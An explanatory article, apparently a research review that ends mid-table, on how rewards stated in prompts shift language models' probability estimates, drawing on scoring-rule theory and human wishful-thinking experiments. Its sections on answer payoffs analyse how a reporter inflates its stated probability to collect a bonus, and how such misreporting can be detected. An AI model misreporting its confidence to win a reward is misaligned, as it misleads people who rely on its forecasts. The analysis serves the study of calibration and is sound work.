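# Effects of prompt-stated rewards and payoffs on language model probability judgments

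## What a stated payoff is and how it should change a truthful estimate

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. If someone asks the model how likely a bridge is to reopen by March, or how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, it will write a number such as 60%, which is its stated probability. People use stated probabilities to forecast events and to decide which of a model's answers to check, so it matters what else in the prompt can affect these numbers.

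A stated payoff is a reward or penalty that a prompt describes, whether or not anyone ever carries it out. For example, a prompt can mention that the user stands to gain or lose money on the event, promise the model a tip for a good answer, or threaten to take away points for a bad one. Economists and psychologists have long studied how real payoffs affect the probabilities people give, and they have a well-developed theory of how such payoffs should affect someone who only wants the money. The theory is useful here mainly because it separates the shifts that an incentive could explain from those it could not.

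It takes a long run of events to show that an estimate of 60% was wrong, because either outcome of a single event is consistent with it. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses for language models. It is computed by sorting the estimates into ten bins, finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that came true, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. Calibration alone is a weak standard. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score is stricter. It is the squared difference between the reported probability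 and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The 30% forecaster averages 0.21, while a forecaster who always knew the next day's weather and reported it truthfully would average zero.

### Beliefs and reports

A person can believe that an event has a 60% chance and report 80%, for example to make a sale. Whether a language model has beliefs distinct from the numbers it writes is disputed, but an analysis of incentives needs some version of this distinction, because a payoff might change either the belief or the reported number.

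Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a working definition of a model's degree of belief. If a single number inferred from some of a model's responses to a case predicts the rest, it is reasonable to call that number the model's degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model sixteen questions about every case, one for a numerical probability and the others for ratings or decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case drives all sixteen responses.

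For the most capable models, the fit was good at predicting responses it had not used, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. For the best models, the stated probability was also a good guide to the hidden number, with over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses. For weak models, that share was much lower.

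Small models can be worse than that. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The paper also reviews several studies that found usable information about confidence in the models' internal activity, and concludes that this information exists but does not reach the output. If a small model writes 100% both with and without a promised reward, the experimenter learns very little about the reward's effect, because the stated probability was already at its maximum.

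Smolin and Wilder had two models write out several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then drew repeated probability estimates from each one. Around half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. So when a model reasons in text before answering, a sentence about money near the top of the prompt could work in two ways. It could change the reasoning, and with it the model's belief, or it could change only the number written at the end. The stated probability looks the same either way, so telling the two apart takes more than one question.

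### Stated payoffs and applied rewards

Language models do respond to applied rewards, which are scores that actually change a model during training or select among its outputs, as when software samples thirty answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. A second version added a penalty equal to the Brier score of the confidence that the model wrote next to its answer. The two versions were about equally accurate, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the expected calibration error was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second. On six other sets of questions not used in training, the gap was smaller but still large,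 0.46 against 0.21.

When a model is trained with the Brier score, the training procedure computes the score and adjusts the parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. If a prompt instead tells a trained model that it will receive points according to the same formula, nobody computes the score, no parameters change, and the model has no way to collect points. The promise can affect the output only as part of the prompt's text.

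A payoff stated in the prompt can still affect the output considerably. A promise of payment for accuracy may work as an instruction to be careful. A mention of the user's investment may make the output resemble what hopeful investors write, or what cautious advisers write to them. A capable model may also calculate which number would earn the most and give that as its answer. Earlier training with applied rewards may have left a model more responsive to mentions of scores and graders than its designers intended, so stated and applied rewards may be less separate in practice than in principle. None of these effects requires a desire for money, and none gives much reason to expect a promise of $1,000 to have ten times the effect of a promise of $100, because both amounts are equally easy to type into a prompt.

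The closest human counterpart to a stated payoff is a payment that everyone knows is imaginary. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) included this condition in an experiment with 301 participants. Estimates made for imaginary payments were less biased than those made for real payments, but noisier.

### Three payoffs on one event

Suppose a city has closed a bridge for repairs, and a forecaster estimates from the available evidence that the bridge has a 0.6 chance of reopening by 1 March. A prompt can attach $100 to this question in three different ways.

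An outcome payoff depends on whether the forecasted event happens, as in this prompt: "You own the café next to the bridge. If the bridge reopens by 1 March, you will earn an extra $100. How likely is it to reopen by then?" The forecaster's estimate does not affect whether they earn the $100.

An answer payoff depends on the estimate the forecaster gives, as in "How likely is the bridge to reopen by 1 March? You will receive $100 if your estimate is 80% or higher." A forecaster who answers 80% or higher receives the $100 whether or not the bridge reopens by then.

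An accuracy payoff depends on how closely the estimate matches the outcome, as in this prompt: "How likely is the bridge to reopen by 1 March? Afterwards we will compare your estimate with what happened and pay you up to $100, more the closer you were."

The reward can also be points or approval, and it can go to the user or to a character in a story instead of the model. The arithmetic depends on what determines the reward. The comparison below is with a payoff-maximizing reporter, who holds a belief p and reports whichever number r between 0 and 1 brings the highest expected payoff. Real forecasters are seldom like this, and a language model may be nothing like it. But if an estimate shifts in the direction a payoff-maximizer's would, incentive is a possible explanation. A shift in the opposite direction needs another explanation.

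### Paying for accuracy

Take the Brier score as the basis of payment. With probability p the event happens and the reporter loses (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p it does not happen and the loss is r². The expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on r. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. So the best report is the belief itself, and a rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For the bridge, if the payment is $100 times (1 minus the Brier score), a forecaster who reports 60% earns $76 on average, and would earn less on average by reporting any other number.

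A scoring rule can look fair without being proper. One such rule pays 1 − |r − x|, where r is the reported probability and x is the outcome. It pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever occurred. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected payment is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is linear in r, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected payment. Someone who believes 0.6 expects to earn 0.52 by reporting 0.6 and 0.60 by reporting 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this rule as its opening example of a scoring rule that gives the forecaster an incentive to lie.

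The sample prompt for an accuracy payoff, with its "more the closer you were", reads most naturally as this linear rule. Taken literally, then, it rewards a report of 100%. The same goes for a promise to pay if the estimate lands within ten points of the outcome, which a forecaster leaning towards yes should meet with 90% or above. Many promises of a tip for accuracy do not specify any rule, and a payoff-maximizer would have to guess at one. Greater overconfidence after such a promise could therefore be a sensible reading of the words. (The problem is special to yes-or-no events. If the question is how many weeks the repairs will take, paying by absolute distance makes the median of the forecaster's beliefs the best answer, which is perfectly respectable.)

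Even a proper scoring rule elicits a forecaster's true belief only if the forecaster cares about the average payment and is indifferent to risk. In an example from Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75, and an investor pays 100 times (1 minus the Brier score). Reporting 0.75 earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5. In general, risk aversion under this rule pulls reports towards 0.5, so a forecaster who believes 0.25 would report a higher number. Unlike optimism, this pull does not depend on whether the event is welcome.

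Liu and Saona describe payment rules that correct the distortion from risk aversion if the designer knows how the forecaster values money. Another method pays in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in cash. A better score then raises the chance of winning but not the size of the prize, so risk aversion no longer distorts the estimate. A prompt can describe either method, but using one to correct for risk aversion assumes that the model was risk averse to begin with.

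### Paying for an answer

If an answer payoff is the only incentive, such as $100 for saying 80% or more, the forecaster maximizes its payoff by saying 80% or more. The best answer takes some calculation when the forecaster also has a reason to be accurate, either a second payment that rewards accuracy or a habit of accuracy that has the same effect.

Suppose that a bonus of b times r comes on top of the negated Brier score, so that higher estimates earn more. The reporter now maximizes −(r − p)² + br. Setting the derivative, −2(r − p) + b, to zero gives

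r = p + b/2.

With p = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the best report is 0.7. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the accuracy score by 0.01 and raises the bonus by 0.02. If perfect accuracy earns $100, the bonus is 20 cents for each percentage point, and the forecaster gives up $1 to collect $2. Such a small bonus moves the report this far because the Brier penalty barely rises over the first few points of exaggeration. Beyond 0.7, the penalty grows faster than the bonus.

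A fixed bonus for reaching a threshold behaves differently. If the prompt offers a reward for any estimate of at least 0.8, a reporter who believes 0.6 must give up (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 in accuracy to qualify, so the offer changes nothing unless it exceeds 0.04, or $4 on the same scale. Once it does, the best report jumps to 0.8 exactly and stops there. The expected payments for the bridge, with a belief of 60%, are these:

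| Reported probability | Brier-based payment | Linear payment | Brier-based, plus 20 cents per point | Brier-based, plus $5 for 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 50% | $75 | $50 | $85 | $75 |
| 60% | $76 | $52 | $88 | $76 |
| 70% | $75 | $54 | $89 | $75 |
| 80% | $72 | $56 | $88 | $77 |
| 100% | $60 | $60 | $80 | $65 |

The two bonuses would produce different patterns in the data. The sliding bonus raises every estimate by the same amount, up to a maximum of 100%. The $5 threshold bonus doesn't change the estimate reported for a belief of 50%, but it moves the estimates for all beliefs from about 58% up to 80% to exactly 80%. A payoff for answering rather than abstaining also works through a cutoff, in this case on the probability of being correct.

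Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove the general result behind these examples in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. If a smooth bonus based on the report is added to any strictly proper scoring rule, the sum is strictly proper only if the bonus is the same for every report. This is because the expected accuracy score peaks at the truthful report and is flat there, so any slope in the bonus at that point moves the best report away from the truth. They show separately that with a threshold bonus, which jumps instead of sloping, a forecaster whose belief is just below the threshold always gains by reporting the threshold instead.

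The size of the shift depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, Lovén and colleagues find that a small sliding bonus moves the report by about b × p(1 − p). For the bridge that is roughly five points instead of ten, and for a belief of 95% it is about one point. For a payoff-maximizer, doubling the Brier-based payment halves the shift and multiplying it by ten cuts the shift to a tenth, but no finite payment for accuracy removes the shift entirely unless a second bonus cancels the first. If a prompt offers both an accuracy payment and a bonus and the model's estimate doesn't shift at all, the model is probably ignoring the bonus rather than balancing the two incentives.

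A term that rewards something other than the reported probability gives no reason to misreport it. The training reward that Damani and colleagues used included one such term, a point for each correct answer. The combined reward could in principle have encouraged the model to choose answers that were certain to be wrong and state zero confidence in them, which earns a perfect Brier score, but they prove that it does not. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly states p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

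Detecting exaggeration from outcomes alone is slow. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of resolved events needed grows with the inverse square of the shift. By their bound, about 600 events are enough to detect a ten-point inflation with a 5% risk of error in each direction, and about 2,400 are enough for a five-point inflation. It is much easier to ask the same question twice, once with the payoff in the prompt and once without, and compare the estimates. This requires no outcomes, but it shows only how far the estimate moved, not which estimate was closer to the truth.

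### A stake in what happens

The café owner gets $100 if the bridge reopens, whatever probability the owner reports. With a belief of 0.6, the payoff is worth $60 on average whether the owner reports 10%, 60% or 95%. An outcome payoff alone therefore gives a payoff-maximizer no reason to prefer any number, and the smallest regard for the truth is enough to favour 60%. This is the case where the arithmetic conflicts most with intuition, which suggests that someone who hopes for the bridge to reopen will rate its chances higher.

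Adding a proper accuracy payment does not change this conclusion. The expected total is the expected accuracy payment, which peaks at r = p, plus $60, which does not depend on r. Armantier and Treich make the general point that a stake in the event leaves every proper scoring rule proper for someone who is neutral about risk. This requires that the report not affect the event. An estimate typed in reply to a private question meets that condition, but a transport minister's published forecast might not, because it could lead the builders to work faster.

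Risk aversion lowers the report. If the bridge reopens, the owner will be $100 better off, so an extra dollar will matter less than it would if the bridge stayed closed. A lower estimate earns a smaller accuracy payment if the bridge reopens and a larger one if it stays closed, so the owner can use it to shift money to the outcome where a dollar matters more. This is hedging, which here means shifting a report against one's own stake so that a good score makes up for a bad outcome. Armantier and Treich prove that every risk-averse reporter hedges this way under every proper scoring rule, and that a larger stake never raises the report.

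The size of the effect depends on how much the money matters to the owner. An owner who values money logarithmically gains the same from each doubling of wealth. If this owner has no money apart from these payments, a Brier-based payment of up to $100 with no stake in the bridge turns a belief of 0.6 into a report of about 0.56, because risk aversion pulls reports towards one half. Adding the $100 stake lowers the best report to about 0.42, which is below one half. If the same owner also has $10,000 in the bank, the best report with the stake is about 0.597. Modest stakes should therefore cause very little hedging in anyone with savings, but a prompt that mentions $100 usually doesn't state what other money the person has.

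Hedging should move a risk-averse person's stated estimate toward the outcome that pays them less. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) used this prediction in an experiment where participants looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Some played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and others played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Everyone also received a payment for accuracy under a proper rule. A risk-averse farmer should want the accuracy payment to be large when prices are low, and should therefore predict a lower price than they expect, while a baker should do the reverse. Hedging could therefore hide wishful thinking or make it look smaller, but could not create a false sign of it. The farmers did predict higher prices than the bakers, so Mayraz could rule out hedging as the cause.

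The same reasoning applies to the desirability effect, which is the estimate of an event when it is made good for the estimator minus the estimate when it is made bad. For a risk-neutral payoff-maximizer, the desirability effect of an outcome payoff is zero. For a risk-averse one, the effect is negative if there is a proper accuracy payment to hedge with, and zero otherwise. Neither risk neutrality nor risk aversion explains a positive effect, where the estimate is higher when the event is good for the estimator.

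There are two narrow exceptions. A reporter who enjoyed risk would shade the estimate upward, adding to the stake instead of insuring it. So would one whose accuracy payment came in a currency that the event made more valuable. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that every scoring rule assumes the reward is worth the same whether or not the event occurs. If the forecaster is paid in vouchers for the café by the bridge, and these are worth twice as much when the bridge is open, the best report for a belief of 0.6 rises to 0.75. An experimenter who scores answers in dollars or points can ignore the second exception. As for the first, it would be odd to assume, without separate evidence, that a forecaster likes risk enough for it to matter over small sums.

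If a model's stated probability rises when the prompt makes the event profitable, the incentive is a poor explanation for the rise. The model's belief may have changed, as seems to happen in wishful people. The model may also be imitating how people with a stake tend to write, or trying to please a user who plainly hopes for good news. A rise under an answer payoff is much less informative, because a pure payoff-maximizer and a model that merely follows hints would then give the same number.

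Experiments with people have found both hedging and its opposite, which leaves two questions about language models. Do stated payoffs, which nobody pays, shift a model's probabilities the way real payoffs shift people's? When a payoff does shift an estimate, does promising a reward for accuracy undo the shift?

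## How payoffs move human probability estimates

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people expect an event more when they stand to gain from it. People often do, but the result depends heavily on whether the experimenter asks for a yes-or-no prediction or a probability.

### Predicting a card

In 1953 the psychologist Francis Irwin gave undergraduates packs of cards in which a known share, from 10% to 90%, carried a mark. Drawing a marked card won points with some packs and lost points with others. Before each draw, the student predicted whether the card would be marked. Across all the packs, students predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them. Irwin had taken the task from an earlier study of children, which found a much larger gap. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw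 it if it won a point, and none did if it lost a point.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, recount Julian Rotter's 1954 objection that Irwin's students had no reason to keep their expectations apart from their wishes, so the points might have changed only what they were willing to say. Later experimenters told people to be accurate or paid them for correct predictions, and still found the effect. Pooling twelve groups of adults who had predicted games of chance, Krizan and Windschitl found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable, which would raise a 50% chance of predicting it to 69%. The ratio was 2.09 in studies that encouraged accuracy and 2.31 in those that did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the reviewers warn that there were too few studies to rule out a real one.

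A yes-or-no prediction can be a misleading measure of how likely someone thinks an outcome is. If half the cards in a pack are marked, both answers are equally likely to be right, so people can predict the outcome they hope for without losing accuracy. The effect of desirability tends to be largest for these packs. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed that most of the effect arises because people who judge the chances realistically still favor the outcome they want when they have to guess.

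In their first experiment, Windschitl and colleagues tightened Irwin's procedure. A computer told each of 15 students what a card was worth, so that the experimenter could not hint at the wanted answer, and every correct prediction earned 25 cents. Students predicted a given card 68.7% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50.0% when nothing depended on it and 38.0% when it would cost them a dollar. The researchers then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A student might win a dollar if the right answer was the whale, whichever answer the student gave. People usually know something that favors one answer to such questions, and the gap shrank to 57.9% against 52.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

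In a third experiment, some questions were nearly impossible, such as whether Paris got its first police force in 1676 or 1667. The gap returned on these questions, at 48.3% against 30.8%. This fits the guessing account, but the support is limited because the difference between these questions and the ordinary ones was not itself significant.

At the end of the two trivia experiments, the students also gave probabilities for each answer. In the first experiment, the average was 51.8% both for answers that would have won them a dollar and for answers that would have lost them one. The form no longer listed the payoffs, so this is a weak test of how a payoff affects estimates while people can see it.

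### Asking for a probability

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1993) looked for the bias directly in probability estimates and had great trouble finding it, as they reported in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. In four experiments, people looked at a two-colour grid or a jar of beads and estimated the probability that a random draw would produce one of the colours. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. Krizan and Windschitl calculated that the estimates in two of the four experiments were lower when the colour would win them money.

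Bar-Hillel and Budescu also asked about events whose probability people could not work out by counting, which perhaps leave more room for wishful thinking. In one pair of experiments, people read stories about two contestants, such as firms competing for a contract. Details that made one contestant more appealing did not make it seem more likely to win. Offering readers a cash prize if a particular contestant won had a slight effect on their estimates. In the last experiment, people estimated the probability that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Some would receive money if it did and others if it did not, and all had a financial incentive to be accurate. Those who would benefit from such a move did not give it a higher probability than those who would benefit if it did not happen.

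Krizan and Windschitl's pooled effect for judgments of likelihood in games of chance is 0.01 standard deviations of people's answers (95% interval −0.10 to 0.12), where 0.2 counts as small. The studies differed by more than chance would explain, and about half leaned towards pessimism, so this average does not prove that stakes never move a probability. In a 1965 experiment by Pruitt and Hoge, for instance, people judged the chance that a light would flash. Those not paid for accuracy gave clearly higher probabilities to flashes that would earn them money (0.55 standard deviations), while the difference among those paid for accuracy was smaller (0.35) and not significant. Outside games of chance, the pooled effect was 0.20 across five groups judging things like contests.

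Some of that remainder may have nothing to do with desire. In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match. These people rated the team's chances higher than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. Describing a team as being "of special interest", with no money offered, raised its estimated chances by about as much. Naming a team makes people think about how it might win, and a promise of money also names a team. An experimenter can largely avoid this problem by making the same outcome good for one group and bad for the other, since the instructions then draw attention to that outcome in both groups.

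### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

Mayraz compared people in this way and found the clearest positive result for a plain financial stake. The participants were 145 Oxford students, none studying business, finance or economics. Each saw twelve charts of prices between £4,000 and £16,000, adapted from real share prices, and predicted the price on day 100. In most sessions, students in the role of farmer earned £1 for every £1,000 by which that price exceeded £4,000, and those in the role of baker earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. Each student's pay depended on one randomly chosen chart.

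On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did (standard error £123). This difference is just under 4% of the range of possible prices, which is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had not always reported their best guess. Including them lowers the estimate to £390, as would be expected if some of them were hedging.

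Mayraz also varied the maximum bonus for a good prediction, from £1 to £2 to £5. One family of economic theories holds that people trade off the pleasure of an optimistic belief against the bad decisions it leads to. In the best-known version, making errors five times as costly should cut the bias to a fifth. The gap between farmers and bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus, about £560 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. With groups this small, the apparent rise could easily be chance and a moderate fall is also possible, but the data reject a fall to one fifth. If the students had simply liked writing down a welcome number, a larger bonus should also have discouraged them. It did not, which suggests that their stake in the outcome had changed what they expected.

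The bias was £628 among the more confident half of the students and £276 among the less confident half. Guessing, which the experiments with cards suggest as an alternative explanation, would produce the reverse, because students who thought prices unpredictable might have seen no harm in choosing the number they wanted. But when charts were compared, the bias was larger on those where students in general were less sure, at £635 against £269. Mayraz also ran two sessions with the stakes cut in half. The bias there was £260, roughly half of that in the other sessions, but this estimate was too imprecise to show that bigger stakes produce a bigger bias.

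*Farmers and Bakers* (Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, 2022) tried to repeat the study with people recruited online, but did not reproduce its result. It used the same two roles and added a third group with no role. The bakers predicted prices $427 higher than the farmers did, so each group leaned towards the outcome that was worse for it. The group without a role fell in between. Farmers who were comfortable with risk were an exception and leaned towards optimism.

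That exception looks like hedging, which appeals only to people who dislike risk. However, Huseynov and colleagues describe paying an $8 fee and a $10 reward for predictions within $50 of the true price, and do not mention paying out the farmers' or bakers' profits. If those profits were imaginary, participants had nothing to hedge, and the study is closer than Mayraz's to a prompt that tells a language model it owns a farm. In the same paper's third experiment, cattle producers predicted the sale prices of bulls in the role of buyer or seller. They did show an optimistic bias, but it disappeared when they also received information about the animals' breeding value.

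### Shocks, losses and gains

Most of these experiments offered people a desirable outcome, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used an unpleasant one. In the first of its five experiments, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory watched a striped patch flash on a screen and said whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one of the two directions was paired with a mild but unpleasant electric shock. If the patch actually tilted that way, the person had a one-in-three chance of being shocked within the next eight seconds, whatever they had answered.

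People correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patches and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. They also stated how confident they were, under a payment method that makes honest reporting the best strategy even for someone who dislikes risk. These stated probabilities showed a similarly small bias. On average, people put the probability that they had seen a dangerous patch at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%.

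The next three experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. In the second experiment, the gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patches was about 17 percentage points. The gap was about 4 points when people combined eight patches shown one after another, and 8.5 points when they judged whether an array of 100 dots held more red or more blue. In all four experiments, the bias was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. Accuracy on trials without any threat fell between accuracy on safe and on dangerous patterns, which is evidence against the explanation that fear simply made people less accurate overall.

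The size of the possible loss had little effect on the bias. Raising the loss from 10 pence to £5 made people report more anxiety, but the bias grew by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance.

The fifth experiment, with 600 people, offered two groups the same possible earnings but described them differently. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a bad pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a good one appeared. The first group showed a bias of about 14 points towards good news, and the second a bias of about 5 points towards bad news. Among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, the pessimism about gains was small and no longer significant, so hedging may account for some of it. Engelmann and colleagues think the difference between losses and gains explains why earlier laboratory work, nearly all of it about gains,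 produced mixed results. The results from Mayraz's farmers and bakers, who could only gain, don't fit this explanation well.

### Paying people to be right

Each of Engelmann and colleagues' first four experiments also compared a small bonus for correct answers with a large one, up to 200 times as big. With the tilted patches and money at risk, the bias was 16.6 points for a bonus of 10 pence and 17.0 points for a bonus of £8. The £8 depended on a single trial drawn at random, so the expected bonus for any one answer was much smaller. People still took longer over the high-bonus trials and said they concentrated harder, but the extra effort could not give them a longer look at a patch that flashed for 150 milliseconds.

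The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, and people could count them. Here the larger bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points but did not significantly reduce the bias over the whole group. Just over half said afterwards that they never counted, and for them the bonus made no difference to the bias. Among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, the larger bonus did reduce it. The few who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and had little bias left to reduce. The reduction is only suggestive, because the groups rest on self-reports and the effect only just reached significance. Still, it is plausible that the larger bonus led people to gather more evidence, which left less room for wishful thinking.

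Other results that Engelmann and colleagues review mostly agree. Payments of up to $50 did not stop American football fans from overrating their own team. Paying for accuracy did reduce self-serving memory errors, where effort might be expected to help. Armor and Sackett (2006), also in the review, found that people were more optimistic about hypothetical events than about real ones, which is particularly relevant to payoffs that are stated but never paid.

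Payment for accuracy can also introduce errors. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances to win a fixed prize. In a common form, the chance of winning equals 1 minus the Brier score. The experiment told participants a probability and then asked them to report it, so an honest answer required no judgment. Some participants received full information about how each report would affect their chances of winning, while others learned only that truthful reporting was in their interest. The fully informed group misreported more, over 40% of the time, and the false reports leaned towards 50%.

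The arithmetic suggests why people might report a less extreme probability than they believe. Someone who believes 80% and reports it has a 96% chance of winning the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Giving up 5 points in one case to gain 15 in the other looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that the first case is four times as likely. When Danz and colleagues showed people the incentives alone, as a plain choice among gambles, most did not pick the one that is best in theory. Mayraz was probably right to tell his students that honesty paid best and to put the formula in a footnote.

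### Paid answers about politics

Accuracy payments have had their largest effects on partisan bias in answers to factual questions. American surveys regularly find that Republicans and Democrats disagree about facts. For example, Republicans have been more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under President Clinton, when it fell. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some respondents small sums for correct answers to such questions, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", it shrank by about 80%. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) reported that paying people for accuracy reduced partisan bias in answers about the state of the economy, as did simply asking them to be accurate.

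Bullock and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap was cheerleading. A Republican who enjoys criticizing Clinton benefits from giving the party's answer whether or not it is true. This benefit amounts to an answer payoff, and a payment for accuracy competes with it. On this view, the money changed what people said but not what they believed. The "don't know" payments are good evidence for this, because someone who was sure that the deficit had risen would have no reason to accept the smaller sum.

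These results have other possible explanations. Payment may have made people search their memories harder, as it made some people count dots, in which case the paid answers reflect beliefs that unpaid respondents had not yet formed. Or people may have given the answer they expected the researchers to mark as correct, without believing it. The gap that remained could reflect sincere disagreement, or a loyalty that people valued more than the small sums on offer. A change in paid answers is therefore strong evidence that the unpaid answers were not firm beliefs, but weaker evidence about what people believed.

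The contrast with the farmers and bakers helps distinguish a bias in what people choose to say from a bias in what they believe. Paying more for accuracy should shrink the first, but not the second unless the payment leads people to better evidence. Applying this to any single result calls for scepticism, because a bias can also fail to shrink when the payment is too small or too confusing to matter.

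### What a human-like response would look like

The experiments give fairly specific expectations for anyone who makes the same changes in a prompt, though more about the direction of the effect than its size, because the effects in humans vary so much from task to task.

| Change to the question | Response that would match people's |
|---|---|
| A gain or a loss depends on a chance event, and the question asks for a yes-or-no prediction | Clearly more predictions of the welcome outcome, above all when the odds are even |
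| The same stakes, but the question asks for a probability | Little or no average shift when the odds are plain |
| The stakes concern something uncertain, such as a future price | A shift of a few percent of the range, more often towards the welcome outcome, and larger when the evidence is unclear |
| The same money appears as a loss to avoid instead of a gain to win | More optimism about losses than about gains |
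| The stake becomes many times larger | Little change |
| The reward for accuracy grows, but no better evidence is available | More effort, the same bias |
| The reward for accuracy grows, and more work yields better evidence | Less bias, among those who do the work |
| The question explains a scoring formula in full | More reports pulled towards 50% |
| A correct answer to a politically charged question of fact earns money | A much smaller partisan gap |

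The first two rows matter most in practice for experimental design. Someone who tests a model only with yes-or-no questions could find a strong bias towards welcome outcomes and conclude that its probabilities are biased too, an inference that would usually have been wrong for people.

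## Payoffs that depend on what happens

To test a language model for a desirability effect, an experimenter can state the odds of an event, give the model a stake in it, and ask for the event's probability. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) used this method with four scenarios.

### An urn, a hurricane and two matches

In the urn scenario, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn that holds 100 pink and blue balls in unknown proportions. The host says that, based on simulated draws, the chance of blue is 25%, 50% or 75%, and the model estimates how likely the ball is to be blue. In the desirable versions, a blue ball wins $100 or $10,000 and a pink one wins nothing. In the undesirable versions, the contestant starts with $100 or $10,000, loses all of it if the ball is blue and keeps it if pink. The neutral version is a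 tutorial round with no money.

The other scenarios offer no cash prizes. In one, a hurricane is approaching Florida, and the character has stayed in a mobile home, stayed in a house, not yet decided whether to leave, left for a shelter at small cost, or left for a distant hotel at significant expense. Yongsatianchot and Marsella count a hit as desirable for people who have already left, which is debatable because a hit would justify the expense but might also destroy the character's home. It is clearer which outcome is desirable in the football scenario, where the question is whether the Orlando Sharks will beat the Miami Dolphins. The character is a die-hard fan of either team at a championship final, a supporter of either team at an ordinary game, or neutral. The last scenario has the same structure but concerns quidditch, the fictional sport from Harry Potter.

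Each scenario came in three forms. One had no role-play, another told the model to imagine itself in the situation, and the third told it that it was Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. The researchers also varied how many simulated trials the stated odds were based on, because people tend to be more wishful when they have less evidence. They ran each combination ten times on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 in the spring of 2025.

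Money had no effect on the estimates for the urn, even at $10,000. The models often stressed objectivity and worked through the calculation. Stakes shifted estimates in both directions only when the model played Taylor in the sports scenarios. At stated odds of 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the Sharks a 66.5% chance when playing a die-hard Sharks fan and a 40.0% chance when playing a die-hard Dolphins fan. DeepSeek V3 showed a similar pattern in quidditch, with estimates of 62.5% and 33.0%. Both models stayed at 50% when the character was neutral. In a few other cases, such as Gemini in football, the estimate for a team rose when the character loved that team but did not fall when the character loved its opponent.

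A second experiment used the urn again, with stated odds of 50%, and added six models, some of which reason at length before answering. One set of prompts told the model to consider human biases and let Taylor's emotions guide the answer. Another set added the sentence "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." With that sentence in the prompt, three of the ten models gave higher estimates when blue won money and lower ones when blue lost it.

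| Model and scenario | Stated odds | Estimate when the event is highly desirable | Estimate when it is highly undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|
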